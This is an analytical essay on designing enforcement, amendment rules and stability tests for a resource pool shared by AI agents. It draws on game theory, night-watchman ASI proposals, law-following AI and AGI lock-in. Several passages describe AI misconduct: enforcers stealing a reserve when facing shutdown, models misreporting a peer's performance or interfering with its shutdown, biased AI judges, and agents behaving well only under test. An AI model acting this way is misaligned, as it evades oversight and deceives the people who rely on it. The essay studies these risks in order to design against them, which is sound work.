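Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* compares two ways to punish a violator. Under community enforcement, the other members stop cooperating, while under specialised enforcement, an enforcer harms the violator directly, at some loss to itself. In the model, producers choose how much to contribute to everyone else's benefit. Enforcers produce nothing but still share in the benefit. They are as selfish as the producers, so they too need a reason to punish violators.

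An enforcer has a reason to punish violations, because producers stop contributing if it fails to. Suppose that an enforcer gets 3 units a day while everyone cooperates, and values each day at 90 per cent of the day before. Continued cooperation from tomorrow on is then worth 27 units to it today, so it will sacrifice up to 27 units to punish a violator if cooperation would otherwise collapse permanently.

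Having everyone also stop cooperating for five days would punish A twice, but it would reduce what the enforcer is willing to spend on the first punishment. If cooperation is worth 3 units a day to A as well, stopping it takes another 11 units from A and 11 from the enforcer, which will now spend only 16 on the first punishment. The table shows A's total loss in these invented cases.

| What A loses for each unit the enforcer spends | Enforcer punishes and cooperation continues | Enforcer punishes and cooperation stops for five days |
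|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 54 | 43 |
| 1 unit | 27 | 27 |
| 0.5 units | 13.5 | 19 |

The community should therefore help with punishment only when the enforcer is weak. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove this more generally. If enforcers can punish effectively enough, cooperation is greatest when they punish each violation once, as harshly as they are willing to, and everyone then returns to normal. If their punishments are less effective, the violator should also have to contribute extra for a while or, where the others can exclude it, lose the benefits of cooperation.

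Specialists also reduce the damage from mistakes. Under community enforcement alone, one agent's accidental violation can set off a general collapse. With specialists, the collapse begins only if an agent makes a mistake and the enforcer then fails to respond. If each independently fails 1 time in 100, the risk of collapse falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Community enforcement alone is more practical in small groups whose members can see what everyone does.

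Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that higher-level enforcers in this model could discipline the lower ones. The community would then have to discipline only the top enforcers, by threatening to stop cooperating with them. No further level of enforcers would be needed, provided that those at the top would lose more if that cooperation ended than they could gain by betraying the community.

Enforcers may not stay within the law. The enforcer in the example has 27 units to lose, so if it can empty a reserve of 30 units and escape, it will. If its operator plans to switch it off in a week, it has only 14 to lose. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention theft by enforcers only briefly and treat preventing it as similar to getting enforcers to choose the right punishment, but it deserves separate attention from designers. It seems wise to pay enforcers a little at a time, keep them in service for long periods,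 and limit how much any of them can seize at once.

The threat also works only for parties whose cooperation the enforcer needs. If A and B supply almost all of the enforcer's income, it loses little when C stops contributing. People would be in C's position once other AIs supplied everything that AI enforcers needed.

### Competing protection agencies

Another way to discipline an enforcer is to let its customers leave. Since the 1970s, libertarian writers have debated whether private agencies could replace the police and courts, with each person paying an agency for protection. The same question arises if A, B and C can each hire an enforcement service and switch to another whenever they like.

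The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that one protection agency would come to dominate each area without anyone planning it. When customers of two agencies disagree, the agencies may fight. If one usually wins, the loser's customers will move to the winner. If each wins near its own base, customers will join whichever is stronger where they live. If they are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and agree to obey a common court, which makes them parts of one system.

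The economist David Friedman (1973) expected competition between protection agencies to last. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, he argued that agencies that fought would have to charge more than those that agreed on arbitrators in advance, because fighting is expensive. He accepted that two or three agencies covering the whole United States might conspire to become a government. But he thought that if there were 10,000, the conspirators' customers could hire other agencies to protect them.

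Tyler Cowen (1992), another economist, replied in *Law as a Public Good* that having many agencies is not enough to prevent a cartel. Agencies need some way to make one another accept an arbitrator's ruling, such as jointly refusing to deal with any agency that ignores it. They could use the same boycott against a newcomer that charged lower prices, so a network strong enough to keep the peace may also be strong enough to run a cartel. Friedman answered that agencies could make separate agreements in pairs, without an industry-wide network.

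With 10,000 agencies, there would be almost 50 million pairs. Software could negotiate that many contracts, but agencies would be tempted to avoid the effort by joining a common exchange, and whoever ran it could exclude newcomers. AI also makes Friedman's large number of agencies less likely. Training a good enforcement model is expensive but running another copy is cheap, so a few suppliers could serve everyone. Even if 10,000 agencies had separate owners, they might rent the same model.

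Cowen's argument doesn't show that collusion must happen. Agencies in a cartel could still gain by secretly undercutting one another, whereas an agency that ignored rulings would invite fights with all its neighbours. But the designer should check who can exclude an enforcement service from the pool. The existing services can protect themselves from competition if they make that decision, and have less control if A, B and C each decide separately whom to hire.

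### One enforcer with few duties

Nozick thought that a dominant agency could develop into a legitimate "night-watchman state", which does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. Two recent proposals would give this job to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people.

The first, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, imagines the United States and China racing to build ASI, each fearing what the other will do with it. They agree to build one system together to keep the peace. The paper assumes that developers already know how to make an AI that does what they intend.

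The second, *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) by the research organisation Forethought, concerns colonies around distant stars. If one galaxy attacked another, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, so they could not deter the attack by threatening to punish it. Forethought would therefore require every probe leaving the solar system to carry an enforcer, or nightwatchman. Forethought extends the idea to contracts. If Andy in the Andromeda galaxy broke a bargain with Earl on Earth, Earl might keep his side for two million years before finding out. A local nightwatchman could check on Andy and hold him to the bargain.

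| | Night-watchman ASI | Nightwatchman on every probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it must prevent | Invasions, large-scale bioterrorism, premature claims to space, and attempts to disable it | Seizing others' property, destroying the universe, and creating suffering on a vast scale |
| What it may inspect | Enough of the world to see threats coming, including the training of powerful AIs | Industrial growth, computing and new ASIs in its colony |
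| What it may do about rival AIs | Block them, or audit them to make sure they won't obstruct it | Make sure they share its aims or cannot interfere with it |
| What it leaves alone | Ordinary crimes and small disputes | Almost everything else about how a colony governs itself |
| Who can change its duties | The major powers, by consensus | Authorities that the colonies accept as legitimate, perhaps through a vote |

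In the first proposal, a warning would usually be enough. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Forethought's version must also stop any probe that tries to leave without a nightwatchman of its own, and it might collect taxes for public goods.

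These duties have a minimal purpose but a wide scope, because the enforcer has to supervise all development of powerful AI to stay stronger than every possible challenger. *A night-watchman ASI* would also have the enforcer stop extortion in negotiations between states. One reader objected that the proposal quietly adds duties that go well beyond keeping the peace, and doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Another asked what would replace war as the last resort when negotiations failed, since the answer would affect every bargain.

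A more basic objection is that nobody could get rid of such an enforcer. The first proposal would let the major powers amend its duties or retire it. The rules would not name those powers, because the United States and China may not matter as much in a century. The author expects the enforcer's limited role to leave larger decisions to a wiser and safer future. Forethought is more willing to call its proposal a lock-in. It suggests that people settle the rules only after long reflection, and that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

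These replies depend on the enforcer following the procedure for retiring it. The community in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model could discipline its enforcers by withholding something they needed. A night watchman that can supply itself and defeat everyone else needs nothing from the community, so it can't be disciplined this way. If it works, it protects even a party with no power, because no coalition can overturn the laws, but its strength also prevents anyone from correcting its aims if they are wrong.

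Forethought accepts this. It would not trust any present government with such power, but thinks it will probably become possible to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified duties. Without a guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose building one. No such guarantee exists for current models, so the proposal depends on technology that people might not develop.

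### A flaw in every copy

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could affect every colony at once. Forethought suggests building them to different designs that enforce the same code, but notes that more designs also mean more chances that at least one is flawed.

Suppose that each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. If all the colonies rely on one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all lose their protection. If ten designs each guard a tenth of the colonies, it is almost impossible that all ten fail, but the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. Ten designs are much safer if a failure harms only the colony where it happens, but a single design would be safer if one rogue colony could destroy everything.

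The designer can avoid this trade-off by having several enforcers guard the same place. *A night-watchman ASI* considers a version in which one system decides what to do, a second checks that the action is within the watchman's duties, and a third carries it out. In another version, a Chinese watchman oversees the United States and its allies and an American one oversees everyone else, but the paper doesn't settle what happens when they disagree. A reader preferred watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to whichever one suited them.

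How much these checks help depends on whether the enforcers make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three enforcers misses 10 per cent of violations:

| Cause of the misses | Violations that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Each enforcer errs independently | 0.1 per cent |
| Half of each enforcer's misses come from a shared flaw | about 5 per cent |
| All misses come from a shared flaw | 10 per cent |

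In the middle case, a hundred enforcers would still miss about 5 per cent. An agent that discovers the shared flaw can also exploit it, so a rare mistake could become a routine way to break the law. Enforcers that run on one model, or on models with similar training, are the most likely to share flaws.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Answering test questions differs from judging violations, but enforcers built from these models are unlikely to be much more independent.

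Enforcers may also favour agents that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This bias can arise without loyalty or secret agreement, because a judge that shares an agent's mistaken view of a rule will see nothing wrong with what the agent did.

Other experiments suggest that some models actively protect others. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. Some misreported the other model's performance or interfered with the shutdown without being told to protect it. These scenarios were constructed, so they are weak evidence of how often working enforcers would do the same. But models do not always shield one another. Ye and Steinhardt's agents readily reported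 their competitors, often falsely, and a few agents in the July 2026 incident tried to stop particular actions by others.

Enforcers may be too lenient or too harsh, so a designer should check for both. One way is to plant violations and compare how often each enforcer reports them when the offender is a copy of itself, another model or a direct competitor. The test should also include honest agents, to reveal false reports. The planted cases have to look real, since an enforcer that recognises them could behave well only during the test. The designer can also stop enforcers from choosing whom they judge and, where the evidence allows it, hide which model each suspect runs on.

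### Enforcers that obey by disposition

Hurwicz hoped that societies would find enough honest intervenors, and AI developers might be able to build them. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles should serve their principals, the people or organisations they act for, but refuse to break the law for them.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their principals' interests. The preprint of *Law-Following AI* (2025) compares a henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the drugs. The legal theorist Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who sees the law only as a forecast of what will happen to him. H. L. A. Hart, a later legal philosopher, pointed out that people can also accept a rule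 as a guide to what they should do, even if they don't think it morally right. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to behave like people who accept the law in this way, whatever goes on in the agents' minds, if anything does.

Their strongest case concerns AI agents that exercise government power, the closest human counterpart to the enforcers' role in the pool. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden but may have nobody to sue if the warden is an AI, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived and the state is immune. No penalty would deter the AI, so its own refusal to break the law would be the main protection.

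Similar refusals protect whole constitutions. A head of state who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with loyal AIs would remove that obstacle. Likewise, A and B would find it harder to discard the pool's laws if their hired enforcers refused to help, even when both offered to pay.

An enforcer's disposition to obey the law can therefore prevent abuses that penalties fail to deter. Suppose that 100 enforcers are each offered a bribe of 10 and face an expected penalty of 8 for taking it. Incentives alone would stop none of them. If training made each of them refuse 95 per cent of the time, about five would accept, and the designer could spend the monitoring budget on catching those five. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to need less policing generally, which would also mean less intrusion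 into people's private affairs.

But if all 100 enforcers run on one model, the 5 per cent may be the chance that that model's training failed. There would then be a 95 per cent chance that no enforcer took the bribe and a 5 per cent chance that all did. This is a good reason to keep the penalties and the outside checks, which Pierucci and colleagues also recommend for ordinary agents.

An agent that follows the law may still fail to enforce it. It would not steal from another agent, but it might ignore a theft by someone else unless the law required it to act. The designer therefore has to make reporting and punishment part of the enforcers' legal duties, and specify when they may use discretion.

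Law-following agents could make rivals more willing to reach agreements. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe (2022) imagines two AI companies that agree to share future profits. One company's AI might secretly earn money and send it straight to shareholders, out of the other company's reach. He proposes that both companies use only law-following agents and let a neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, examine how the agents are trained. He thinks this arrangement would "probably not be watertight" but would give each side much more assurance.

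The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will be disposed to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail in leading models and may work less well on systems smarter than people. An agent could also behave lawfully in tests and differently once it had power. Requiring agents to pass an evaluation before deployment would catch some failures, but the evaluators would face the same problem as a designer who plants violations.

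There may also be a market for henchmen, because some principals will want agents that break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that law-following agents could refuse to deal with agents that have not proved they follow the law, or that advanced chips could be designed not to run uncertified agents. The first measure is a form of community enforcement and works only if enough agents take part. The second is regimentation, and it gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the certificates.

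Even an agent sincerely trying to obey the law has to decide what the law requires. It might predict how a court would rule, but it must not factor in its own ability to bribe the judge or hide evidence. Some rules never reach a court, so there would be no ruling to predict. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open which laws an agent must follow and how much legal risk it may take. They doubt that perfect obedience is desirable, partly because some disobedience helps legal systems develop.

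Consistent obedience also creates a danger, because if every enforcer follows the same court, one judge's ruling could change how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law for AI agents to panels of judges drawn at random from across the country. For the pool, the designer could draw judges from all three groups and delay any ruling that greatly changes what enforcers may do.

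Better courts would not help if the law itself were unjust. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3* pointed out that an AI that strictly followed the law in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. O'Keefe agreed that the problem was difficult and needed more work. A less extreme version could arise in the pool if A and B could lawfully vote to reduce C's share to nothing. Even enforcers that refused every bribe would then carry out the decision.

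## Changing the laws as power shifts

Stable laws may become unstable when one group grows stronger. In the pool, A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 units of power and proportional shares of the value, and no pair gains by overturning the laws if a takeover would destroy 0.40 of the value. Suppose B's operator then installs a better model, which raises B's power to 80. B now has more than half of the total of 145, enough to overturn the laws alone. It would then get 0.60 of the original value, compared with 0.35 under the laws.

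A and C should then agree to raise B's share to 0.60, because they would get nothing after a takeover. An institution therefore needs a way to change its laws. But A may see the change coming and attack B first, while A is still strong enough to prevent it.

### Why a declining group may attack first

Political scientists have studied this danger in wars between states. War destroys part of what the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful bargain should leave both better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may fight anyway. They may misjudge each other, because each knows its own strength best and has reason to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer to war.

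Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that research has relied too heavily on explaining wars by what the two sides don't know about each other. After a few years of civil war, the two sides usually understand each other well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

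A two-period example shows how the commitment problem works. Suppose that A and B share a pool worth 1 in each of two periods, and that B is growing faster. A fight in the first period settles who gets the pool in both periods and destroys a share *d* of its value. A would win a fight with probability *p* now and *q* later.

If A fights now, it can expect 2*p*(1 − *d*). If it waits, the most B can give it in the first period is the whole pool, worth 1. In the second period B will offer only what A could then get by fighting, which is *q*(1 − *d*). A therefore fights now if

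2*p*(1 − *d*) > 1 + *q*(1 − *d*).

| *p* | *q* | *d* | A expects from fighting now | Most A can get by waiting | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.18 | fights |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.36 | waits |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.00 | fights |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.12 | waits |

With the numbers in the top row, a fight leaves B with 0.18 on average. Both groups would prefer a deal in which A took the whole pool in the first period and 0.70 of it in the second, for a total of 1.70, and B got the remaining 0.30. B would promise this, but by the second period it could expect 0.72 from fighting and would no longer accept 0.30. A knows this, so it fights while it is strong. Similarly, the rulers in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's example kept absolutism because the middle class could not commit to stopping at constitutional monarchy.

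B might be more generous in the second period than the formula assumes. If B kept only the 0.72 it could win and left A the other 0.28, A would get 1.28 by waiting. That is still less than 1.62, so A would fight anyway. A would wait if the fight were destructive enough. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, *d* would have to be above 0.375.

### Groups that grow at different speeds

AI groups may be especially prone to this problem. An operator can replace the model behind all its agents in a day, while states usually take years to gain on one another as their economies grow. If A learns that B will have a much better model next month, A has a month to act before B gets stronger.

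*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. A state that expected to be helpless afterwards would have a *q* of 0. In the two-period example, it would fight even with only a 60 per cent chance of winning if *d* were 0.1. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, and if *d* were 0.5, even a state certain to win would gain nothing by fighting.

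People who expect AIs to overtake them are also in A's position. AIs could promise them a generous share of future wealth, but people would have little means of enforcing the promise later. This gives people a reason to restrict AIs now, even if both sides would do better under a lasting agreement.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the pool lasts four periods, a fight settles all the periods that remain, and *d* is 0.1. A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after the first period. If A fights at once, it can expect 4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.16. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period and 3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.08 afterwards, a total of 2.08, so it fights. Now suppose its chance falls to 0.5 after the first period and reaches 0.4 only after the second. A could still expect 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 from a fight in the second period, so waiting is worth up to 2.35.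 B can then keep the peace by giving A a large enough share of the pool in each period.

A designer could therefore require groups to move their agents to new models gradually, say a tenth of them each week. The delay would hurt B, but probably less than a fight would. The requirement is hard to enforce if B's power comes from agents outside the pool.

Powell shows that power can also shift without either group growing, for example when there is an advantage to striking first. Suppose that each group would win with chance 0.56 if it attacked first and 0.44 if the other did. A group that decides to negotiate lets its rival attack first, so its own chance of winning drops by 0.12. If *d* is 0.1, that drop is enough to make very patient groups fight. Striking first may be a large advantage in software, because whoever changes the scheduler's passwords first can lock everyone else out. If every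 password change took a week to take effect, the other groups would have time to respond.

Groups may also bargain over a source of power. States do this when they argue over a mountain pass, and AI groups do it whenever they divide computing power. Giving up a little computing makes a group slightly weaker in the next negotiation, so it may have to give up more. Powell reports Fearon's finding that this process need not lead to war if each concession changes the balance only slightly, but that a sudden jump in power can cause one. If overturning the laws takes more than half of all power, a transfer that raises a group from 49 to 51 per cent may be worth fighting over, while one from 30 to 32 per cent probably isn't.

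Finally, a group may attack because guarding against a rival forever is too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose A gets half of the pool but spends 0.15 per period guarding its share, which leaves it 0.35. If A has an even chance of winning a fight that destroys a tenth of the pool's value, it can expect 0.45 per period from fighting, because it would no longer need guards if it won. Shared enforcement makes this kind of war less likely if it costs each group less than guarding its own share.

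### Voting on the voting rule

If the groups avoid a fight, they still need a procedure for changing the laws, and they may disagree about the procedure too. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study self-stable voting rules. A voting rule is self-stable if no alternative rule would win a vote held under it.

Suppose that A, B and C have to choose how many groups must approve a change to an ordinary law. A and B want to adapt quickly, so they would let any one group make a change. They would accept two approvals more readily than three. C prefers two approvals to either one or three. If the same number of approvals is enough to change the voting rule, no rule lasts:

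| Approvals needed | Who wants a different rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One | C | C raises the number to two by itself |
| Two | A and B | A and B lower it to one |
| Three | All of them | They agree to lower it to two |

Barberà and Jackson also found situations in which no self-stable rule exists. One solution is to make the voting rule harder to change than ordinary laws. If changing an ordinary law takes one approval but changing the voting rule takes two, C can no longer raise the number of approvals an ordinary law needs alone, and A and B don't want to raise it. If ordinary laws need two approvals, the designer has to require all three groups to approve any change to the voting rule. C will then block any attempt to lower the number.

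Barberà and Jackson define a constitution as a pair of voting rules, one for passing ordinary laws and one for changing the first rule. They call it self-stable if society would not vote to change it. This depends on what the voters want, which can change as power shifts. Suppose agents A, B and C need one approval to pass an ordinary law and two to change that rule, and B falls behind the others. B may begin to fear the laws that A could pass alone, and so prefer that ordinary laws need two approvals. If C agrees, the two of them can make that change without a fight.

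If all three groups had to agree to amend the voting rule, A could block the change, and B and C might then overturn the laws altogether. Self-stability covers only what groups can do by voting, so a designer also has to compare the votes needed for an amendment with the power needed for a takeover. A group that has outgrown its share may choose a takeover if an amendment is much harder, but a majority can vote away a weak group's share if amendments are too easy.

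### How long national constitutions have lasted

National constitutions provide some evidence about this balance. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on more than 900 constitutions, nearly all of those adopted since 1789. They estimated that a constitution typically lasts about 19 years. The US constitution is still in force after more than two centuries, while a few countries have replaced theirs more than twenty times.

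Wars, coups and other crises ended many constitutions, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found design features that went with longer lives. One was flexibility, or how easily a constitution could be amended, presumably because people could adjust it to new conditions without starting again. Another was inclusion, or how many groups took part in writing and approving the constitution. Those groups had a stake in it and knew what it promised them, so they were more likely to notice violations and resist them.

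The third feature is detail. The more detailed constitutions tended to last longer, which is more surprising because a short statement of principles might be expected to age better than a long list of provisions. One explanation is that parties who have spent months bargaining over details have more to lose by starting again. Detailed provisions also make violations easier to recognise, which helps people resist violations together, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

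These are correlations, so they are only moderate evidence that copying the three features would make an institution last longer. Peace may make it easier both to include everyone in drafting a constitution and to keep that constitution. A constitution can also remain formally in force for decades while the government ignores it.

The findings suggest that the pool's laws should state in advance what happens when a group's power changes. For example, a group whose power has doubled could call a review of the shares within 30 days, and every group would have to take part. The groups would then not need to negotiate a procedure during a crisis. A might still attack if it expected to lose too much in the review, so the designer would still have to keep the shifts gradual. Reviews would also have to be far more frequent than in human politics, because the balance of power among agents could change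 several times in a single year.

### Aims that could last for millions of years

Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. AI might let one generation bind many later ones. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build an institution that pursued the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution.

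Governments have fallen for several reasons. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders grow old, and their successors have other ideas. New technologies favour new values, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Soldiers and officials sometimes join a rebellion or refuse to stop one. An institution that governed the whole world through AI agents would have no foreign enemies on Earth, no ageing leaders and no need for human soldiers.

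The institution would first have to preserve its aims. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its founders would have thought about new problems. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. Computers can preserve such records almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point in the record, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. If the copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster.

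A perfect record of the aims is not enough, because the agents that carry them out have to learn about the world, and what they learn might change what they want. Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this:

- For an important decision, the institution starts fresh copies of the original mind, which have had no chance to drift. It gives each copy the facts in a different order and lets them discuss the answer.
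- It often resets working agents to a state that it has already tested.
- If an agent needs a long memory for its job, other agents that have learned less supervise it and test it repeatedly.
- If an argument keeps changing agents' aims, the institution prevents its agents from hearing that argument.

A majority vote among copies removes random drift but not a flaw they all share. Shared flaws are also the main weakness of enforcers that run on one model. Fresh copies may help reveal a change that all the working agents have undergone, but not a mistake that was in the original.

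The institution would also have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, which it might have if most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, or from settling in space beyond its reach. It would avoid the commitment problem by preventing power from shifting.

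Finnveden and colleagues' argument also assumes that developers can align AGI, or make it pursue the aims they intend. They think this would be easier for a dominant institution than for companies in a race. Such an institution could use AI no more capable than humans, and could run slow and expensive checks because it would have no competitors. If nobody works out how to align AGI, they expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world, so ordinary human politics would probably not continue in that case either.

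They are confident that a society could preserve information and defend itself, but less confident that it could prevent drift, because they cannot rule out every possible cause. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens. Nobody can run a test that long, so they argue from engineering principles. The claim that copies can preserve data is much better supported than the claim that a whole institution of learning agents would keep its purpose.

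The founders might choose bad aims and make them permanent. Finnveden and colleagues add that an institution might try to prevent drift by halting philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that its agents never face a question the founders had not considered. Constantly resetting and testing AI minds could also be seriously wrong if those minds can suffer.

Permanence could come from a series of smaller decisions. A government might first seek enough stability for a few decades, then extend it to centuries as the technology improved. Leaders might want this stability for their own safety, because if AI made technology and politics move many times faster, they could face several lifetimes' worth of upheaval within a few years.

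However, the same technology could also help groups that disagree. Finnveden and colleagues point out that they could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise, as Yudkowsky and Soares think rival AIs might. Such an enforcer could guarantee A its 0.70 in the second period, so A would no longer have a reason to attack. But the enforcer would have to remain stronger than B, so, as with the night-watchman proposals, nobody could correct it if it were flawed.

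Finnveden and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which an institution resists every change except those from sources its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The pool's designer could fix the procedure for amending the laws but let the shares be amended. This seems much safer than fixing the shares, but a flaw in the procedure could then last as long as the institution.

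### Enforcement that prevents reform

Laws can also become hard to change because enforcement is too effective. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) points out that human authorities have only ever been able to detect some violations. AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale might detect and penalise even the smallest. Kolt calls this "perfect enforcement" and thinks it would probably worsen people's relationship with the law.

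Perfect enforcement by AI agents would prevent civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to show that it is unjust. It could also obstruct lawful reform, because people who wanted to challenge a law might face penalties before they could bring their case to court. A government that controlled the enforcers could also use them to silence its critics, and a company that controlled them could tell them to ignore violations that served its interests.

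Perfect enforcement can also keep anyone from finding out that a law is outdated. Suppose the pool's laws forbid jobs longer than two hours because long jobs used to crash the scheduler. A new scheduler can handle them, but the agents won't know this until somebody runs one. If the enforcers miss half of all violations, some agent will probably run a long job, and the others may notice that nothing went wrong. But if the enforcers stop every long job at the limit, the agents never see that evidence, and the law stays.

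The laws could deliberately allow the experiments that imperfect enforcement allows by accident. This would be better than making the enforcers less reliable, since they would then also miss more thefts from C. Any group could apply to run long jobs on a small, separate part of the pool for a month. An agent could challenge a law before breaking it, or break it openly and have the penalty suspended until a judge had ruled. The laws could also forbid enforcers to penalise anyone for criticising the laws or proposing new ones.

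Kolt also worries about the opposite problem, that AI agents might rewrite laws so quickly that people could not tell what the law was. Agents that write or enforce the laws they are subject to could also weaken those laws for their own benefit. In one of Kolt's examples, an AI agent drafts lenient rules on cryptocurrency so that it can trade online. A designer could guard against both problems by requiring a notice period before any new law takes effect and by keeping agents from voting on their own exemptions.

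No existing enforcers come close to catching every violation, so these arguments are speculative. But the designer has to write the amendment procedure before enforcers become that capable. If A and B could pass an ordinary law against proposing new shares, and the enforcers caught every violation, C could never lawfully ask for its share back. A law that restricts later amendments should therefore need more approvals than any other.

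## Testing a design in populations of AI agents

A designer can calculate whether the laws give every coalition enough, but agents may not behave as the calculation assumes. The LLM agents in the shared fishery kept laws they knew how to improve, and the agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate that nobody had planned for. The designer can look for such surprises by running a simulated pool before anyone relies on the real one.

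### Building the test

Törnberg proposes comparing populations of AI agents that have the same models, tasks and resources but different laws, so that any difference in results is probably due to the laws. Researchers can rarely do this with human societies, whose laws vary along with their people, wealth and history. He would repeat each trial, and would vary several rules in combination because two rules that work separately may undermine each other. He proposes this as future research and reports no results from it.

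To test stability, the designer has to make an overthrow possible. Suppose A, B and C prefer different divisions of the pool and can send private messages. If groups that together hold more than half of all power jointly submit new settings, the scheduler accepts them, then shuts down long enough to destroy a share c of the pool's value.

The designer should also test laws that ought to fail. Under the present laws, B and C would gain from a takeover if c were 0.10 but lose from one if c were 0.50. If the laws last in both cases, the agents may be too passive to overturn anything. The test is informative only if agents overturn the laws more often when they would gain from doing so.

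Running both cases with and without private messages gives four versions. If overthrows happen only when agents can talk privately, the laws depend on partners being hard to find. The designer can also raise B's power from 35 to 80 partway through to see whether A attacks before B becomes too strong.

Each run of the simulation should end on a random day, because a penalty taken from later shares won't deter agents on a day they know is the last. Agents should also work with the real scheduler software, since a simulation with a fixed list of moves cannot reveal a route like the package cache. Ruan expects adversarial agents to treat institutions as obstacles to get around, which is a good reason to reward one group for finding loopholes. The designer should also repeat the test with more agents. Lee and colleagues point out that a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents may fail when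 many flood the communication channel.

### What to record

The designer needs a log of violations that the enforcers don't control. If the enforcers' own reports are the only record, a population whose enforcers ignore every theft will appear to have no thefts.

| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Unlawful acts per 1,000 actions, from the designer's log | Agents that do nothing, or have stopped running, also break no laws |
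| Share punished | Violations followed by a penalty on the responsible group | Enforcers that punish everyone score well, so count penalties on innocent agents too |
| Attempts to replace the laws | Lawful proposals and secret plots, counted separately, with how far each got | Most plots may fail, so counting only overthrows would miss them |
| Recovery | Days until violations and punishment return to their earlier levels after an attack | The laws may recover while one group permanently loses its share |

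To measure recovery, the designer has to cause some damage, for example by switching off half of the enforcers for a day. Two populations with identical records up to that point may respond differently. One may return to normal within a week, while in the other the agents learn that nobody is punishing theft and keep stealing after the enforcers return.

### How little a few runs prove

Suppose the laws survive 30 independent runs. If each run has a chance *p* of an overthrow, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the designer can therefore rule out only overthrow rates above about 9.5 per cent per run.

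| Runs, all without an overthrow | Highest true rate still compatible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 30 | 9.5 per cent |
| 100 | 3.0 per cent |
| 300 | 1.0 per cent |

The 9.5 per cent risk of an overthrow applies to each run. If a run represents 15 days and the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one overthrow within a year is about 91 per cent.

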